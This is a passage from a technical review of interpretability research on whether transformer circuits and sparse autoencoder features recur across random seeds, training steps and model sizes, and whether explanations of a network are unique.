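| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

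Wang and colleagues treat the different head indices as a sign that the detailed implementation is a matter of chance, but most of those differences are only in labeling. The number of heads per job is more informative. Two runs used two heads for the previous-token job and two for the copying job, and the other two runs used one head for each.

Different models can also produce similar shapes more easily than one might expect. Renumbering the heads doesn't affect the distances between tokens, so the plots show how the models group tokens but not which heads do the grouping. In the run that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation and separated tokens that most heads supported from tokens that most heads opposed. Such a broad contrast may depend more on the text than on how a particular model works. UMAP can also distort distances, and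 Wang and colleagues compared the four shapes by eye.

Still, the smaller structures recurred too. In every run, the shape had a fin made of space tokens that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many spaces came before. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model counts the spaces, but have not worked out how. In two of the four runs, a cluster of these tokens broke away from the main body before the fin formed, but this did not happen in the other two.

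## Task circuits in networks that differ only in seed

Few neurons in a GPT-2 model have a close counterpart in another trained from a different seed. The circuit for a particular task might still recur, because it needs only a few components and other components could do the same job. To find out, researchers have to locate the circuit separately in each model and compare them.

They most often use indirect-object identification, the task on which Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with Pythia. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Researchers had earlier found a circuit with roughly three stages in GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version released by OpenAI. Some attention heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others bring this information to the last position and make later heads attend less to "John". The later heads,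 called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

### How many heads carry the answer

He and colleagues used interchange interventions to count the heads that carry the answer. They paired each sentence with a donor sentence that repeated the other name, which changed the right answer from "Mary" to "John". They then replaced some heads' outputs at the last position with those from the donor run and checked whether the model now ranked "John" above "Mary". Circuit size is again the smallest number of heads for which this swap succeeds more often than a chosen threshold.

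The experiment covered GPT-2 small and the five Stanford runs of the same size. For each model, it tested every combination of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 sentence pairs. It also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them, in case a smaller circuit used heads outside those 14.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
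|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the Stanford models need two each. This gap can't be attributed to the seed, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately and the Stanford models also use a different attention scaling in each layer. The five Stanford models differ from one another only at the 95% threshold, where two of them need a third head.

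Even this difference depends on the threshold. Any threshold from 48% to 90% gives two heads for all five seeds, and 98% gives three for all of them. The best pair's success rate does vary across seeds, from 90.5% to 97.5%, too wide a range to be explained by chance in which sentences were sampled (the standard error is below 0.7 points). But the best pair for seed 777 is only 0.6 points above the 95% threshold, so a new sample of sentences could change its count.

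The heads are more alike than the counts suggest. In each seed, exactly one pair passes 90%, and one of its heads is always in the ninth of the 12 layers. The other is in the eleventh layer in four runs and the tenth in one. However, He and colleagues did not test whether heads at matching depths have the same function. In GPT-2 small, the three heads are in the eighth and ninth layers, and all belong to the group that steers name movers away from the repeated name.

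These counts cover only part of the circuit, because exchanging outputs at the last position does not change the heads that detect the repeated name earlier in the sentence. Two runs could differ in those heads and still get the same count.

He and colleagues found more variation among 30 of their recurrent parity networks, which had six hidden units each and were all 100% accurate. At the 90% threshold, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The choice of test inputs can't explain this spread, because the researchers calculated the success rate of every set of units over all 512 possible cases. So the networks distribute the parity information differently, but one that spreads it over three units may still use the same algorithm as one that stores it in two.

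### Circuit size changes during training

A single run can also change its circuit size. He and colleagues examined saved checkpoints of the seed 21 model from the second half of its training:

| Training steps | Success rate of the best pair | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 95.8% | 2 |
| 250,000 | 93.7% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 94.4% | 3 |
| 350,000 | 94.0% | 3 |
| 400,000 | 96.3% | 2 |

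Task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout. The success rate varied by only 2.6 points but crossed the threshold twice, so a researcher who stopped this run at 300,000 steps would have reported a larger circuit than one who let it finish. The search at each checkpoint covered only heads that were influential at the end of training, so it may have missed a better pair at earlier checkpoints.

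The best pairs in the five finished models span 7.0 points, compared with 2.6 for this one run over time. The seed therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of the stopping point, although one run is weak evidence of how much the others change during training.

### Six runs that look up a code word

In the six language models that Xu trained to repeat a code word from earlier in a story, the seeds appear to differ much more. Xu looked for the responsible heads by measuring how varied each head's output was across prompts with different code words:

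variety = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the output's squared size that lies along direction i. The result is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and 20 if they are spread evenly over 20 directions. A head that always attends to the same position gives much the same output whatever the code word is, while a head that finds the code word gives a different output for each one.

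In the first run, this measure rose from about 2 to more than 20 in four first-layer heads as the model learned the task. After training, these heads put 14–27% of their attention on the code word, compared with at most 6% for any other head in the layer. Xu applied the same measure to the other five runs. The table shows how many heads were identified in each of the eight layers, except the second to fifth, which had none.

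| Seed | First layer | Sixth | Seventh | Eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (first run) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 271 (second run) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 149 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 256 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 123 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 314 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Xu emphasizes that each seed uses different heads and notes a few that several seeds share, such as head 13 in the last layer. Neither observation means much, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. Five of the six runs look broadly similar when compared by layer, and one differs from the rest.

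One experiment on the first run supports this contrast without relying on head numbers. Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered the first run's accuracy only from 0.995 to 0.94, whereas removing four heads from those layers in the second run roughly halved accuracy.

However, the first layer may matter in both runs. As described earlier, removing the heads at the first run's four positions hurt the second run as much as removing its own four heads. Xu's measure could easily have missed first-layer heads in the second run. It changed by only 9 to 11 for the selected heads. Xu reports that no first-layer head exceeded 11, so some may have scored as high as the selected ones.

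The two runs also differed in accuracy when Xu compared them. The first had passed 90% by step 1,000, while the second was at 53% at step 2,000, when Xu removed its heads. The second run might have come to rely on other heads by the time it mastered the task.

Xu also suggests that the second run's circuit, which seems to span more layers, helps it handle longer gaps and distracting text. The second run scored 0.66 on a test of this, compared with 0.33 for the first run. But in Xu's tables, the first run's score on the same test falls from 0.94 at step 800 to 0.22 at step 4,000. Because the score varies so much within one run, a difference of 0.33 between two runs is weak evidence about their circuits.

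Whether researchers remove heads singly or together can also affect such comparisons. Removing the first run's four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points, or 37 in total, while removing them together lowered it by 69, because the heads' functions partly overlap. If another seed had more of this overlap, single-head tests would make its circuit look weaker even if it performed the same function.

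### When and where specialized heads appear

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the smallest of the PolyPythias models, handle ambiguous words. The seeds can be compared by when a mechanism forms as well as where. "Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a head that attends from "lamb" to the word before it could help a model tell the two meanings apart.

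They first examined the standard Pythia-14M model. They measured the distance between its representations of an ambiguous word in two sentences, and scored the model by how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses were. The distances explained 15% of the variance in the ratings, compared with about 60% for the best Pythia model. Two heads in the third of the six layers attended strongly to the clue. Disabling them lowered the score by about three percentage points more, on average over training, than disabling two other heads in that layer.

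In all nine seeds, attention to the clue rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the scores changed sharply at similar times. The head that attended most to the clue was in the third layer in about half the seeds and in the fourth in the rest. The PolyPythias seeds changed the batches as well as the starting weights, so the order of the data could also explain this difference. Rivière and Trott, however, describe the runs as having read the same text in the same order.

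It is also unclear whether these heads specialize in ambiguous words. When Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb" in the standard model, one of its two heads attended to "of" instead of "friendly", so it was mostly attending to the previous token. They did not repeat this test or the ablations in the other seeds. The clue always came directly before the noun in the sentences those seeds were tested on, so a previous-token head would have looked the same as a disambiguation head.

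This explanation fits the results of Sean Trott's separate study, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. In the same nine runs, Trott found that previous-token heads also tended to form in the third or fourth layer. The two results may therefore describe many of the same heads. Xu found one exceptionally strong previous-token head in each of three larger models. These heads were in the seventh of 12 layers, the fourth of 12 and the sixth of 24, so the layer varies across models as well as across seeds.

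The timing is more regular. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and found that attention to the previous token rose at around step 1,000 in all of them, after about two billion tokens. The rise came slightly earlier in larger models and reached a higher peak. The curves of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are high partly because any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. The checkpoints are also too far apart to show small differences in timing. Heads that formed at step 600 would look the same as heads that formed at step 900, because the nearest checkpoints are at steps 512 and 1,000.

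### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Researchers who report that a circuit recurs in another model can mean quite different things. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" to make such claims more precise:

- **Function:** the components do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear after a similar amount of training.
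- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way, as when an induction head uses what a previous-token head has written.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four criteria as additional evidence. The five Stanford models correspond closely in position because the pairs of heads that carry the answer lie at similar depths. Xu's first run differs from the other five in this respect.

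Trott measured only where previous-token heads attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. The study therefore does not show that these heads correspond in function, the one axis of correspondence that Trott considers essential.

### The same steps with changing heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks included indirect-object identification and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

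At each checkpoint, they estimated how much corrupting each connection between components would change the output. They then kept only as many of the highest-scoring connections as they needed to preserve 80% of the model's performance. To test this circuit, they ran the model with everything outside it receiving activations from a sentence with a different answer.

Name-mover heads appeared after two to eight billion tokens of training in models of different sizes, as or just before the models improved at indirect-object identification. Later in training, some heads did their original job more weakly or stopped doing it, yet performance held up. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the overall algorithm stayed the same even as the heads carrying it out changed, and that models of very different sizes used similar algorithms.

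Their results show that the heads can change within one run while the algorithm persists, so different heads in two seeds may not mean different algorithms. But the results don't show that two seeds will share an algorithm, because successive checkpoints inherit their weights from the same run and the models of different sizes all learned from the same data.

The same kind of head can also play a different role in another model family. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of a name that has already appeared and the model is about to predict. They hurt GPT-2 small's performance on indirect-object identification by suppressing the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help in Pythia, because there they mainly suppress the name that appears twice.

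Heads do not always change with further training. Xu followed a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters as its training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads met the criterion for induction heads before and after. But the second phase was short (about half a billion tokens by Xu's estimate) and both collections were English web pages, so this was a much milder test than training from scratch on 300 billion tokens.

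Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have larger circuits, and that circuit size could fluctuate considerably during training. He and colleagues found no steady growth with model size when they tested three Qwen models on recalling the capitals of countries. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed three heads at the 90% threshold, while the one with 1.5 billion needed two, and all three were at least 99.9% accurate. The two studies measure different things, since Tigges and colleagues count connections throughout the network and He and colleagues count heads at the last position. Both measures also depend on a cutoff, which may explain some of the fluctuation that Tigges and colleagues saw. In the seed 21 model, a small drift in the success rate was enough to add a head to the count and later remove it.

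## Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model

Many researchers study features extracted with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the language model's own neurons and attention heads. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. It also starts from random weights, so retraining it can produce a different dictionary. Most studies of how random seeds affect SAEs keep the language model fixed and retrain only the SAE. If the two dictionaries disagree, that limits what a researcher can conclude from one of them, but it is not evidence that two language models would differ, because both SAEs were trained on the same model.

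### How an SAE works

Let h be the model's activations at one layer for one token. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here z contains one number per feature, which measures how active the feature is, and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The function σ keeps activity at zero or above. Training minimizes

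loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·penalty(z)

A ReLU SAE is trained with a penalty on the total activity of its features, weighted by α, so a larger α leaves fewer features active. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty, because it keeps only the k most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

Like neurons in a layer, features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so researchers have to match them before comparing two SAEs. They usually count two features as the same if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46° or less). This threshold is far above chance, since among 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14. Some researchers match many-to-one, taking the nearest feature in the other dictionary even if it is already matched to another feature. Others match one-to-one,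 choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity.

Two features whose decoder vectors point in the same direction may still function differently. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical decoder vectors but never be active on the same input, or be active on exactly the same inputs but have perpendicular decoder vectors. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also testing whether removing each feature has the same effect on the output. In the vision model it studied, more of the matched pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

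### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only their starting weights. They matched features one-to-one between SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia-160M.

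Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had only the second SAE could easily conclude that the model did not represent these abbreviations.

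Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each feature recurs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, and again varied only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

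On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The remaining 38% fell in between.

The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Given the size of each group, about three unstable and 38 stable features are active on a typical token. To compensate for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

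Many unstable features responded to spelling patterns, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable features more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically generated descriptions of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones.

Stability also distinguished real structure from plausible descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but the features' descriptions could still score highly on automated tests.

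### Why the figures differ so much

The average reappearance rate is also the expected share of features that will match in one other run, so 75% can be compared directly with 30% and 42%. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the gap:

- **Model and layer:** Llama 3 8B is far larger than GPT-2, and its SAEs read the output of a feedforward layer instead of the residual stream.
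- **Dictionary size:** the Llama dictionaries had eight times as many features, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries.
- **Sparsity:** both teams found less agreement when more features could be active at once.
- **Matching rule:** Paulo and Belrose required the encoder vectors to match too. Whether the matching was one-to-one made little difference in either study.

Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increases overlap. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports the same trend with a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, the overlap between seeds reached 20% after training on 200 million activations. SAEs trained repeatedly on a sample of only about 12,000 activations had almost no features in common.

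Results can therefore differ widely even for one layer of one model, so a percentage of shared features is hard to interpret without the training details. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the third layer of Pythia-70M. With 64 features active at a time, about 64% of features in one run had a decoder match in both other runs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the same layer, and under 10% had a match at the same threshold. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found even lower rates in larger models, with unique matches for 2.7% of features in Gemma 3 and 2.3% in a Llama model.

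In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured how dictionary size affects SAEs trained on Gemini text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. At each size, they compared SAEs trained from two seeds by matching their decoder vectors one to one.

| Features in each dictionary | Active at a time | Features matched | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
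| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of features that match falls, but the number that match rises 38-fold. The largest dictionaries also had twice as many active features, which may explain some of the fall.

Peng and colleagues propose that the embeddings are built from a fixed set of basic features. A small dictionary has room only for the most common ones, and a larger one keeps many of these while adding rarer ones. As this theory predicts, 72.6% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary they trained. Paulo and Belrose are less optimistic, and regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations but not as a complete list of what the model uses.

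### When the axes are arbitrary

An SAE can recover the same information in every run but represent it with different features. Suppose part of the model's activity lies in a plane, with points spread evenly in all directions. One run could produce dictionary A, with three features in this plane pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another could produce dictionary B, with three pointing at 60°, 180° and 300°.

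Either dictionary can reconstruct any point exactly with at most two active features. For a point at 30° and distance 1 from the center, A uses 1.15 of its 0° feature and 0.58 of its 120° feature. B uses 1.15 of its 60° feature and 0.58 of its 300° feature. The two dictionaries have the same average loss, so the training objective doesn't distinguish between them. But each feature in A is 60° from the nearest feature in B, with a cosine of 0.5, so none match. This is called basis ambiguity, where separate training runs recover the same plane but can represent it with different axes.

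The ambiguity disappears if the points cluster in particular directions. If most lie near 0°, 120° and 240°, A needs only one feature for each of those points while B needs two, so training favors A.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of these features independent directions and put the other 20 in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

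In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run also spanned nearly the same space as those from another. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar pattern in a one-layer model, where two SAEs learned different features but had very similar feature spaces overall.

However, the shared space in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane, with an effective number of dimensions about 60% of the total, compared with 80% for the stable features. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures 60% of a vector's squared length on average, so some overlap would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable feature.

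Basis ambiguity is compatible with the theory of basic features. Peng and colleagues prove that the correct dictionary is unique among those of the same size and sparsity if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and no small group of their directions is close to linearly dependent. Three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent, so they fail the second condition and the proof does not cover them. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often real activations satisfy that condition.

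### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run, using six statistics for each feature. The best predictor was neighbor crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary.

Predictions based on crowding alone ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for predictions based on how often a feature was active and 87% for those based on all six statistics. This test was easier than predicting the stability of every feature, because Lim and colleagues excluded features that matched in only one of the two other runs.

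Features in crowded regions were more stable, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable because crowding might leave more freedom to choose axes. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best matches. This is evidence against the explanation that crowded features only seemed stable because another dictionary would nearly always contain something similar, even if it was not the true counterpart.

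This result may still be consistent with the shared-subspace account, because unstable features that spread over hundreds of dimensions can share a subspace without having any close neighbors.

A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-410M as one trained on Pythia-410M's own features. It did worse than guessing on GPT-2 until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model, and then it ranked pairs correctly 77% of the time. It also transferred poorly from an early stage of SAE training to a late one.

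### What more stable dictionaries cost

The simplest remedy is to choose a different kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on the same GPT-2 layer. In the table, explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
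|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but they need nearly three times as many active features as a TopK SAE to reconstruct the activations about as well. JumpReLU offers a better compromise. It reconstructs the activations as well as the TopK SAE with 80 active features, and it has about a third as many unstable features.

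The training objective also affects how stable features are across seeds. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Braun and colleagues found that features varied between seeds when they trained SAEs purely end to end, to preserve the model's output, but were stable when they trained SAEs to reconstruct the activations.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs. By the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used, the shared portion of active features rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty permanently switched off about 90% of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 features in the SAEs that used 40 at a time. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mainly by reducing the dictionary's size, but they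 did not test this by training a small dictionary without the penalty.

They also tested steering, in which researchers add a feature's decoder vector to the model's activations to change what the model writes. They report that the penalty raised the success rate from 6.3% to 13.0%, counting only features with a usable description. All 300 sampled features had a usable description without the penalty, but only 185 did with it. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0%, so most of the improvement depends on excluding them.

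Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on automated interpretability but slightly lower on two tests of targeted edits to the model.

This method requires training several SAEs, although four were enough for frequently recurring features to dominate the new dictionary. It also discards features that appear in only one run, some of which may be interpretable, like the one for country names in court citations. Some of the chosen features became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that directions specific to one seed can help reconstruction.

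### Retraining the language model as well

When researchers compare the features of two language models, the share of features that match between two SAEs on one model is the baseline.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* used nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant would. The study then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations. After this rotation, the SAE's explained variance on the second model was within 0.025 of its value on the first. The models may therefore store much of the same information along different axes. But the result does not show that an SAE trained separately on the second model would find the same features.

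Another result from this study is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the models' axes differ by a random rotation. SAEs trained on different models had closely matching decoder vectors before any alignment, with an average best cosine above 0.9. With a random rotation, the best matches should be below 0.2.

One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoders changed little. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, two SAEs with the same starting weights but different data orders shared 30% of their features, compared with 20% for SAEs with different starting weights. Paulo and Belrose warn that features in adjacent layers may have been easier to match in a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 because all of its SAEs used the same seed.

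*PhysSAE* (2026) retrained both the network and the SAE, using small networks that solve equations from physics. Matched features from three SAEs trained on the same network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. But a measure of where the causal effects were concentrated was stable across networks trained from different seeds, so a summary of a network can be reproducible even when individual features are not.

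Comparing when features are active avoids the problem of rotated axes. Peng and colleagues did this for two embedding models with different designs, Gemini and Nemotron. In dictionaries of 131,072 features, about 11,000 pairs, or 8%, had an activity correlation of at least 0.7. The matches included features for mechanical bearings and for comments in computer code. Finding out how many of the missing matches are due to differences between the models would require the same comparison between two SAEs trained on Gemini alone.

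## Many valid explanations of a single trained network

A single trained network can have several explanations. Two sparse autoencoders can describe it with different features, and different circuits can explain the same behavior. In statistics, a model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters fits the data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the term to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation of the same behavior meets the criteria in use. They tested whether explanations are identifiable using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

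### Several ways to compute XOR

Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network built by hand shows how several explanations can arise. It has four hidden neurons:

| Inputs x1, x2 | A = ReLU(x1 − x2) | B = ReLU(x2 − x1) | C = ReLU(x1 + x2) | D = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
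| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs ½A + ½B + ½C − D, and anything above ¼ counts as 1. Removing C and D leaves outputs of 0, ½, ½ and 0, which are all correct. Removing A and B instead gives the same outputs. A and B check whether one input is on without the other, while C and D check whether at least one is on but not both. The network therefore contains two complete circuits that use different algorithms.

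Even a single neuron can be interpreted in two ways. Neuron C computes OR if any activation of 1 or more counts as "true", and AND if only an activation of 2 does. Both interpretations are consistent with the full network's output.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then explained it using two strategies. The first was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that made no errors. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer, looking for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total, not counting those that only swapped the labels 0 and 1.

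In the second strategy, researchers propose an algorithm and then try to locate it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 suitable formulas for XOR. They looked for neurons that could represent each formula's intermediate steps, and used interchange interventions to check that changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the steps. Both formulas passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 perfect alignments between steps and neurons.

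These totals exaggerate the variety because they count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Still, two different algorithms passed the same causal test in the same network.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks trained from other seeds, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks in which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

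The number of explanations fell as a single network learned more logic gates at once, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decline because a network that learns more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently. Language models are far larger than these networks and also learn far more tasks. If both trends hold for language models, their size would increase the number of explanations and their many tasks would reduce it.

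To look beyond logic gates, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Combining any of them with the unchanged earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network. But the part they searched had only three neurons per layer before the output, so this is weak evidence about much larger networks.

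They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. In their experiments, more than one candidate remained even when they kept only the simplest explanations. A stricter rule would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. In the hand-built example, this would rule out both two-neuron circuits, because each ignores half of the output for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The correct description would be that the network uses both algorithms. Alternatively, researchers could accept several explanations if each is good enough for predicting or controlling the network.

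### Distinct circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that language models also contain several distinct circuits for a single behavior. They required each circuit to work with all other connections set to zero. Their search gives every connection in GPT-2 a score and adjusts the scores to minimize

loss = circuit's error + λ₁ · size + λ₂ · success of the rest + λ₃ · overlap

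The λs are fixed weights. The third term penalizes a circuit if the rest of the network can still do the task, and the last penalizes connections that earlier searches selected.

Two circuits for indirect-object identification chose the right name every time. One used 1,158 of the network's roughly 32,500 connections, and the other used 1,289. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in at least one of them. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap between two accurate circuits was 5–11%.

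Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance, but two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46 connections, or 1.9%. The circuits therefore shared about twice as many connections as expected by chance, even though the search penalized overlap. They may also be less independent than the small overlap suggests. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, but the remaining network scores only 46%, about the same as guessing. Either the second circuit needs the shared connections or the other active connections interfere with it.

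Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. The team takes this as evidence against a common core. But this is a strict test, since a connection that each search has a 90% chance of finding has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits. The 11 connections alone also gave the right answer over 90% of the time, as one would expect of a common core.

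Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three connections, which were still 86.7% accurate. They run from the input to the first feed-forward layer, from there to an attention head, and from that head to the output. The head receives no input that could guide its attention, so it should attend about equally to every word. Such a circuit can do little more than count words, which could be enough because the wrong name appears twice and the right one once. If it does work by counting, it works differently from the name-mover heads. A circuit can therefore be accurate in isolation without showing what the model normally does.

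Removing any one of the three connections from the full model hardly affected accuracy, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues also found accurate circuits that avoided all three, but only when they ran separate searches on sentences with the right name first and sentences with it second. A circuit for only one word order could succeed by always choosing the name in the same position, so it may be solving an easier task.

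### Interchangeable circuits in Pythia

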